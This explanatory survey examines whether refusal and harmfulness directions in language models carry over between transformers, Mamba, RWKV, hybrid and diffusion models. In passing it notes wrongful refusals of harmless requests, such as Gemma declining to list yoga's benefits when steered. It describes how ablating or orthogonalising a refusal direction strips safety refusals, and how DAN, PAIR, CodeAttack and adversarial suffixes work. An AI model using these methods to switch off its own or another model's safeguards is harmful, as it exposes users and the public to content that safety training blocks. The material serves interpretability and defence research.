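# Whether refusal and harmfulness representations are shared across language model architectures

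## What a refusal direction is, and how the architectures differ

Chat models are language models trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse requests that could cause harm. If a user asks one for a phishing email, it usually gives a stock reply that begins with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Developers add this behaviour late in training. In many chat models, refusal corresponds to a single direction in the space of values the model computes while producing its reply, and removing that direction makes the model stop refusing.

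Researchers first established this for transformers, the design behind most language models. Among the designs now competing with it, state-space models such as Mamba carry information along a text differently, and diffusion language models such as LLaDA write by filling in blanks instead of going from left to right. Do these models arrive at the same internal signals for "this request is harmful" and "I should refuse"? If so, a safety monitor built to read a transformer's internals might work on a Mamba model after some translation, and so might an attack that switches refusal off.

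### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then goes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3 8B and 80 in Llama-3 70B. The list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*.

A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes an output and adds it, so the activation at any depth is a running sum of what the earlier layers have written at that position. This sum is the *residual stream*, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it the centre of their account of how transformers work. Leaving out position information and normalisation, one transformer layer does the following:

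$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. Only the attention term uses information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Mamba and RWKV differ from a transformer mostly in what they use in place of the attention term.

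An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent features, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a claim, as directions in that space. A direction is a unit vector, and its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the feature is present. If they are right, a feature's direction is easy to find, because subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average activation with it should give a vector that points in that direction.

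### Difference in means, step by step

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) turned that idea into a procedure in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Later studies of refusal adopted the procedure, sometimes even using the same number of prompts.

1. Collect 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Hold back another 32 of each kind for validation.
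2. Run the model on every prompt and record its activations at each layer, at the tokens that follow the instruction. These belong to the chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.
3. For each layer $l$ and position $i$, take the mean activation over harmful prompts, $\mu_i^{(l)}$, and over harmless ones, $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtract: $r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$.
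4. Pick the best of these candidates (one for every pair of layer and position) on the held-out prompts.

The last step, choosing one candidate direction, needs a quick measure of refusal. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They summed the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply and took the log-odds, so a positive score means a refusal is more likely than not. They chose the candidate whose removal gave the lowest score on harmful prompts, subject to two conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the score above zero on harmless prompts, and removing it had to barely change the model's predictions on those prompts (a KL divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions, below 0.1). They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because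 a direction so close to the output may encode little more than the word "I". Deleting such a direction would stop the model from writing a refusal without affecting the earlier processing that led to it.

Two interventions then test the chosen direction. *Ablation* removes the component of an activation along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

*Addition*, the simplest form of steering, adds the unnormalised vector: $x' = x + r$. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token position, so that the model could never represent that direction. They added the vector only at the layer where they had found it, again at all positions.

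An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows the arithmetic. Three harmful prompts give (5, 2), (7, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (6, 2). Three harmless prompts give (1, −1), (3, −2) and (2, 0), with mean (2, −1). Then:

- $r$ = (6, 2) − (2, −1) = (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6).
- Along $\hat{r}$ the harmful prompts score 5.2, 6.2 and 6.6, and the harmless ones 0.2, 1.2 and 1.6.
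- The harmful mean scores 6, and ablating it gives (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6).
- The harmless mean scores 1, and ablating it gives (2, −1) − 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6), the same point.
- Adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives (2, −1) + (4, 3) = (6, 2), the harmful mean.

So ablation erases the average difference between the two groups, and addition moves a typical harmless prompt to the position of a typical harmful one. Ablation also shifts the harmless prompts, from an average score of 1 to 0. It does not restore a neutral state, which is one reason to check that the model still behaves the same way on harmless prompts.

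The interventions matter more than the subtraction. Harmful test prompts differ from Alpaca requests in topic, tone and phrasing as well as in harm, and a difference in means includes all of these differences. Many directions could therefore separate the two sets without affecting what the model does next. But if removing a direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, the direction plays some causal part in refusing.

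### The first results

Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 open chat models, all transformers, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

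They scored each reply in two ways. A refusal score checked for any of twelve phrases such as "I apologize" or "As an AI". A safety score came from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The two scores can differ. One ablated model gave a recipe for a bomb made of baking soda and citric acid, which contains no refusal phrase but is harmless. Another replied that it could not help with a break-in at a chemical plant, then outlined one. Phrase matching alone would have misjudged both replies. Every attack success rate in this field has the same problem, because each depends on how some judge classifies the replies.

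Subtracting the $\hat{r}$ component from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, $W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W$, makes the change permanent and is mathematically equivalent to ablating at run time. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate after this edit was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B it was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, and 79.9% without it. The edited models kept most of their ability. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests mostly changed by about a point, although Qwen 7B lost about six points on school mathematics problems. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

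Even among these transformers, the direction was found in different places. The selected layer was 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The best direction came from the last token of the prompt in nine of the 13 models, and from a few tokens earlier in the others. A shared refusal signal can therefore hardly mean one at the same depth, and it cannot mean one with the same vector values, because each model has its own coordinate system.

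Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". They could not tell from their data, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. Later experiments have separated harmfulness from refusal.

### How information moves between tokens

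In a transformer, *attention* moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query, compares it with the key at every available position, and uses the match scores to take a weighted average of the values at those positions. Most chat models use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This explains the choice of tokens in step 2 above, since no position has access to the whole instruction until the instruction ends. A template token *before* the instruction has the same activation whatever the user asks, so the difference in means there is exactly zero.

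Attention keeps every earlier key and value, and its memory use grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe this as not compressing the context at all. Their alternative compresses it into a state of fixed size, which the model updates token by token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, write the update for Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, as

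$$h_t = \Delta_t B_t\,x_t + e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = D x_t + C_t h_t$$

The first equation updates the recurrent state $h_t$ from its previous value and the current input $x_t$. The second computes the layer's output $y_t$. $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training, but the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the *step size* $\Delta_t$ from each token. $B_t$ controls what enters the state, $C_t$ controls what is read out of it, and $\Delta_t$ controls how much the state changes. The scan is called "selective" because these three quantities depend on the token. Earlier state-space models used the same settings for every token, so they could not vary what they kept in the state depending on the token.

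A special case that Gu and Dao work out makes the step size easier to grasp. With a state of one number, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, their full update reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = 1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$$

Suppose the state is 10 and the next input is 2. A step size of 2.3 gives $g_t$ = 0.9 and a new state of 2.8, so little of the old content remains. A step size of 0.105 gives $g_t$ = 0.1 and a new state of 9.2, so the input barely changes the state. A small step is appropriate for a filler word, and a large one for the start of a new document. Attention has no equivalent to this step size because it never has to discard anything.

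Falcon Mamba has no attention. It has 64 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, which each layer expands to 8,192 channels with 16 state values each (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024, *Falcon Mamba*). Each layer's state therefore holds about 131,000 numbers, however long the text is. At the end of a long request, any information the model uses about the beginning must come from this fixed-size state.

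A Mamba layer still adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does. The difference-in-means procedure needs only this stream, so it carries over unchanged. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) was an early test of whether steering vectors and other transformer tools work on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. Methods that inspect attention do not carry over. For example, Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense suffix that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests, and found that it shifts the attention of eight important attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) from the instruction to the suffix. Falcon Mamba has no attention heads, so this analysis cannot be applied to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed how recurrent states store information, and how to trace cause and effect from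 one update to the next, as open questions.

RWKV reaches a fixed-size state by a different road. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, describe its fifth and sixth versions, built from residual blocks shaped like a transformer's, with "time mixing" in place of attention and "channel mixing" in place of the MLP. Both parts begin with a *token shift*, which blends the current token's activation with the previous one's in proportions that the model learns separately for each channel. Time mixing then forms a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from the blend and adds their product to a state that is constantly fading:

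$$S_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t^{\mathsf{T}} v_t$$

Each entry of $w_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the state in one channel decays. These rates are constant in RWKV-5 but depend on the text in RWKV-6, which makes RWKV-6 similar to Mamba, as Peng and colleagues note. Gu and Dao had already described the main mechanism of an earlier RWKV as the ratio of two state-space models. A match between Mamba and RWKV in how they represent refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of a universal signal than a match between either of them and a transformer.

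Hybrid models use both mechanisms. Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues released Zamba2 in sizes up to 7.4 billion parameters (*The Zamba2 Suite*, 2024). Each model is a stack of Mamba-2 layers with an attention block at roughly every sixth layer. To save parameters, the larger versions alternate between only two distinct attention blocks throughout the stack. Information about a harmful request can therefore reach the end of the prompt through either the Mamba-2 layers or the attention blocks, and both write into the same residual stream.

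### Training objective is a separate matter

All the models so far learn to predict the next token. LLaDA does not, and people often list it beside Mamba as a different "architecture". That is misleading. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built LLaDA as a plain transformer of 8 billion parameters, close to Llama-3 8B in most of its dimensions. What they changed was the task. In training they draw a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, replace each token by a mask symbol with probability $t$, and have the model predict all the missing tokens at once. The loss counts masked positions only:

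$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is the partly masked version and M is the mask symbol. To answer a request, the model starts from a fully masked reply and fills in every position. It then masks some of its guesses again, usually the least confident ones, and repeats. With four equal steps, the first step keeps about a quarter of the guesses and masks the rest again.

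LLaDA needs the text on both sides of a gap to fill it, so Nie and colleagues removed the causal restriction and let each token attend to the tokens before and after it. This changes where a refusal direction can appear. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) uses the formulas of Arditi and colleagues, taking mean activations from a single pass over the prompt and then ablating the direction at every layer, position and denoising step. But it adds the template tokens before the instruction to the candidate positions, because those tokens can attend to the whole request in LLaDA, whereas in a causal model they can't attend to any of it.

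"Architecture" therefore covers two differences that can vary separately: how a model mixes information between tokens, and what it learns to predict.

| Token mixing | Next-token prediction | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral | LLaDA |
| Recurrent state | Falcon Mamba, RWKV-6 | DiffuMamba |
| Both | Zamba2 | DiffuMamba-H |

The lower right of the table comes from *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2026), which replaces attention with Mamba layers in masked diffusion models. Each Mamba layer runs one scan forwards and one backwards and adds the results. A hybrid version has one attention layer in every five. Singh and colleagues also trained a transformer version on the same data with the same objective. Masked diffusion evidently does not depend on attention, since the three versions had similar average perplexity over seven text collections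 at 1.3 billion parameters (lower means better prediction): 55.4 for the transformer, 55.1 for the Mamba version and 51.2 for the hybrid.

The two differences are not perfectly independent, since the masked objective calls for two-way mixing. Llama and Falcon Mamba share an objective and a left-to-right order, but Falcon Mamba replaces attention. LLaDA keeps attention and differs from Llama in both objective and order. If a refusal direction carried over between Llama and Falcon Mamba but not between Llama and LLaDA, attention would be unlikely to explain the failure. Completing the set of comparisons would take a recurrent diffusion model that refuses, which is harder to find. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, but the recurrent DiffuMamba models stop at 1.3 billion and have had only pretraining, without the chat training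 that teaches a model to refuse.

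## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harmfulness. This ambiguity is a serious problem when comparing models, because a model may learn what harm looks like from ordinary text and learn to refuse mainly in chat training. Two models could then agree on which requests are harmful but have little in common in how they produce a refusal, or the reverse. Whether models share a representation of harmfulness and whether they share a representation of refusal are therefore separate questions that may have different answers.

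### Judging and refusing come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in three transformer chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. When they left out the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Part of the refusal computation seems to happen at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. So they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the entire prompt.

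At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed the centres of two clusters: harmful requests that the model refused, and harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at prompts where the model misbehaved, either by accepting a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the last instruction token, these prompts grouped by harm. The accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, they grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse or accept. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, but the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of prompt grouped by harm in all the models.

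Zhao and colleagues compute the harmfulness direction by subtracting the means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction by subtracting the means at the last prompt token. In Llama-2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

This evidence doesn't settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues note that the last prompt token may also encode harm, and that the model may have misjudged the requests it wrongly accepts. Steering alone can't distinguish these explanations, because adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers needed a task in which the model would use different words to judge a request harmful than to refuse it.

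Their solution was to put the request inside a question. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
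|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No (when added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No (when added) |

The bomb example is more telling. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction represented a judgement of harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It is much more plausible that the refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context, while the harmfulness direction changes the answer about harm.

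That reading raises doubt about whether the refusal direction represents refusal itself. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, since a true refusal would decline to answer. The author who replied largely agreed, saying that the name "refusal direction" was mainly a functional description and that the direction might only elicit refusal tokens. The author expected that a model not instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No" would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last layers to avoid finding a direction for the word "I", but the inversion test suggests that this precaution may not entirely remove the problem.

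### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and a detector

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. At each position, Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts by which cluster their activations were closer to. The refusal score dropped below zero overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases, the model complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness signal also hardly changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

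Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt when its activation lies nearer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. It roughly matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The gap was widest on prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion, where they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard.

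*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives further reason to think that a model can register harm without refusing. It covers 12 models from four transformer families, including base models, which have had no chat training, and "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove refusal. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached a mean AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But a high AUROC shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it, so the inversion test is stronger evidence.

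Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Two models' harmfulness directions might therefore match for requests about weapons but not for requests about fraud, even if their refusal directions matched in every category.

### Attacks in the plane of the two directions

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, each prompt has two scores, and different attacks should land in different places on the plane they form. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, plotted three attacks in this way for Llama-3.1 8B. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and took each direction from the same position as Zhao and colleagues. DAN asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, PAIR rewrites the request until it sounds acceptable, and CodeAttack hides it inside a programming task. At layer 27 the results were:

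| Input | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Both signals, during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR | Negative | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but successful PAIR prompts scored high on that direction. A high refusal score is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

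The last column needed new directions because the model is now writing its reply. Chua and colleagues built them from activations averaged over the reply's first 32 tokens. The refusal direction is the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful replies, and the harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful replies minus the mean for harmless ones. They had to ablate the refusal direction to get harmful replies. They take the high scores during DAN and PAIR replies to mean that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. They may be right, but a direction built from harmful text should score high on harmful text whether or not the model can act on it.

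HARC itself is a training method that ties the two signals together, so that an attack can't suppress one and leave the other. On a harmful prompt, the main loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines of the activations with the two directions and $m$ is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when both cosines are at least 0.5. On harmless prompts a matching loss penalises any positive cosine, and similar terms apply to the reply. The average score of four attacks on Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.430 to 0.092. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 0.157, but it raised wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, from 10.9% to 23.9%. HARC lowered them to 3.5%. CodeAttack barely moved, from 0.350 to 0.290. Its activations are almost perpendicular to both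 directions, so the loss has hardly any signal to amplify. And anyone with access to the weights can undo the whole defence with about 160 harmful examples.

Chua and colleagues also write that the directions "transfer" across five model families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma). They mean that they ran the same procedure separately in each model and found a similar arrangement of directions, not that they carried a direction from one model to another. The arrangement still varies between models. In Llama, the cosine between harmfulness and refusal peaks around layer 12 and falls in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5 7B, it has no such peak and stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Yet the five-family comparison places Qwen, with Mistral, among the models whose two directions are most entangled in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with those low cosines. The attacks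 also scored differently in the two models, with DAN and PAIR prompts each scoring moderate to high on both axes in Qwen. Llama and Qwen are transformers of similar size, so a comparison with Mamba has to account for this much variation among transformers.

### How many dimensions refusal has

So far refusal has been a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that it occupies a larger region. Instead of subtracting means, they trained a vector by gradient descent to do three things: make the model answer harmful requests when ablated, make it refuse harmless ones when added, and leave its replies to harmless requests alone when ablated. They then trained several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would work as well:

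$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A *concept cone* is the set of directions formed by combining refusal directions with non-negative weights. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction would work against the others. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled at random from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. As they added dimensions, the worst sampled directions became much weaker, and this happened faster in smaller models.

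Perpendicular directions need not be independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and when they ablated it, the difference-in-means signal shrank in later layers. They set a stricter standard, *representational independence*, under which ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still jailbroke the models more often than random vectors did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, each direction added to a joint ablation made it more effective, and four together worked better than the difference in means.

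This is good evidence that there are several ways to switch refusal off, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses several signals. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target replies for training by steering the models with the difference-in-means direction, so all the directions they found were trained to reproduce its effects. They acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They do show that input text can suppress one of the independent directions, but they used adversarial suffixes trained to do so, which jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

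*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compares refusals made for different reasons, such as that a request is dangerous, is too vague, or assumes the model has a body. It uses 11 sets of prompts, including one of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and estimates a direction for each set from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Some of that spread may come from topic, since the prompts differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusal.

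When used for steering, however, the directions looked almost interchangeable. Joad and colleagues added each of them in Gemma, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, on 200 test prompts chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Nearly every direction raised both refusal rates, often to 100%. The exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which changed almost nothing. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses everything, but weaker steering showed the same trade-off, with both rates rising a little more slowly for the non-safety directions. The replies did differ in style. One direction produced replies about not being human, another terse confusion, and others moral disapproval.

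Joad and colleagues found that after ablating the main safety direction, Qwen answered 12.5% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, Llama 14.1% and Gemma 1.8%. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets had a much larger effect, raising these figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The exact figures deserve caution, because Joad and colleagues also say that ablating the safety direction removes most safety-style refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma.

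### Why one axis can still dominate

The defender of a single direction has a reply, and simple arithmetic makes it concrete. Imagine 11 unit vectors in which every pair has a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues found. Each vector then has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5}{11}} \approx 0.74$$

with their average. The axis through the average accounts for 55% of the vectors' total squared length, and each of the ten other dimensions for under 5%. Suppose that only this common axis controls whether the model refuses. Steering along any of the 11 vectors moves the activation 0.74 units along the axis for every unit added, so pushing about a third harder gives the same effect as steering along the axis itself. But ablating one vector still leaves 45% of the common component in place, whereas ablating the average removes all of it. That is roughly the pattern in the experiments: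 interchangeable under steering, weak when ablated singly, strong when ablated as a mixture. Real directions are less regular than this. In Qwen, the direction from wrongly refused harmless prompts changed 73.5% of outcomes alone.

Joad and colleagues found something similar with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small set of features appeared in every type of refusal, while many others were specific to particular styles or subjects. On this account, refusal has many dimensions, but whether a model refuses depends mostly on one of them.

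The latest test mostly supports the single axis for safety refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions are useful for steering refusal. They used three statistical methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from 200 contrasting pairs in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction was enough both to induce and to suppress the refusals that come from safety training. The methods produced different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones.

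General refusal was harder to remove. Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, and took directions from pairs of replies to the same harmless query, one refusing and one complying. Ablating even five dimensions did not reliably remove these refusals. It had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Directions from the safety contrast also did little. They conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. That may be right, but the two experiments also built their contrasts differently. The safety directions come from prompts, before the model has written anything, while the general ones come from the last token of a finished reply. A direction that describes a refusal after it is written may be a poor way to control the decision to refuse.

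### What the usual contrast mixes together

If harm, refusal and wording each add their own part to an activation, the usual difference in means is

$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = a\,v_{\text{harm}} + b\,v_{\text{ref}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

Here $v_{\text{harm}}$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the two directions, $a$ and $b$ are how much each contributes, and $\Delta_{\text{wording}}$ covers topic, tone and phrasing. When a model refuses every harmful prompt and accepts every harmless one, more data of the same kind cannot separate the three terms. This ambiguity also appears in the literature's terminology. Wollschläger and colleagues call the same vector a refusal direction in one paragraph and a harmfulness direction in the next, and *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* uses "harmfulness direction".

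Zhao and colleagues obtained two directions from one kind of contrast by reading at different tokens, which changes the proportions of $a$ and $b$. But their rule about positions comes from causal transformers. In LLaDA, the last instruction token can attend to the template tokens after it, so it may not reflect harm more than refusal. A recurrent model might also divide the two differently. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with misbehaving prompts and inverted replies on either kind of model before using the labels.

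Better contrasts exist, though none is perfect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the mean for prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean for those it did. This contrast is based on behaviour, but refused prompts will usually be more harmful, so some of the harm signal remains. Wang and colleagues compared a refusal with a compliant reply to the same request, which holds the request constant but measures text that the model has already produced. For harmfulness, the most useful prompts are harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

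Wording is the hardest confound to remove. CodeAttack prompts have harmful intent but score close to harmless ones, which hints at how much wording may matter. Either the model doesn't detect harm inside code, or the harmfulness direction partly tracks how people usually phrase harmful requests. Two models trained on similar text could easily represent phrasing in similar ways.

If a direction found in Llama also separates harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon Mamba, the models may share a signal for harm, a signal for refusal, or only a sensitivity to certain words. If adding the direction makes Falcon Mamba refuse, sensitivity to wording becomes a less likely explanation, but the direction could still represent either harm or refusal, since both kinds can cause refusals. Only something like the inversion test would distinguish them. A poor match between directions is also ambiguous. Within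 Gemma, refusal directions with cosine similarities of about 0.5 had nearly the same effect under steering, so two models whose directions match no better than that could still share the axis that determines whether they refuse.

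## Measuring whether two models represent things alike

A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions in Gemma is informative because both directions lie in the same space. Llama-3.1 8B and Falcon Mamba have separate spaces, so a cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is not informative. Activations in both models have 4,096 numbers, and the cosine multiplies numbers at the same position, but those numbers have no connection across the two models.

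### Why raw vectors do not compare

Suppose model B's space is model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so a prompt at (x, y) in A is at (−y, x) in B. If A's harmfulness direction is (1, 0), B's is (0, 1).

- A harmful prompt at (4, 1) in A sits at (−1, 4) in B. It scores 4 along each model's own direction.
- A harmless prompt at (1, 2) in A sits at (−2, 1) in B. It scores 1 in both.
- The cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, although the two models separate the prompts in exactly the same way.
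- Turning B's space back by 90 degrees takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the cosine becomes 1.

Training does not rule out such a rotation. If a later layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, a model that has $Vh$ instead and multiplies it by $WV^{-1}$ computes the same result, because $WV^{-1}Vh = Wh$ for any invertible $V$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the starting weights of a simple linear network can influence which $V$ a training run ends with, and that more data need not remove the difference. Since $V$ can stretch the space as well as rotate it, even the distances between activations may differ between two runs of the same recipe. In that network, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) removes this difference in distances.

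A small non-zero cosine between directions from two models doesn't show whether the directions represent the same feature. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two unrelated features in Llama and Falcon Mamba would typically give a cosine of this size, but so would the same feature if one model's space were a random rotation of the other's.

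One remedy is to align the spaces before comparing directions, as Bosco and Srinivasan did with a fitted rotation. The other is to compare how the prompts relate to one another inside each model, which requires no alignment.

### Three scores

Researchers can give two models the same $n$ prompts and record one activation per prompt. For each model, the distances or similarities between these activations form an $n \times n$ table. Rotating a model's activations does not change its table, and the two tables are the same size even if the models have different widths.

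*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the two tables of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho\big(\{d_A(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_B(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here $d_A(i,j)$ is the distance between prompts $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $\rho$ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products. Let $K_A$ hold the dot product of every pair of activations in model A, after subtracting the mean activation. Then

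$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ prompts closest to prompt $i$:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

| Score | What it compares | What it leaves out |
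|---|---|---|
| RSA | The order of all pairwise distances | Rotation, scaling, and any distortion that keeps the order |
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | Rotation, uniform scaling, and most of what happens along weak directions |
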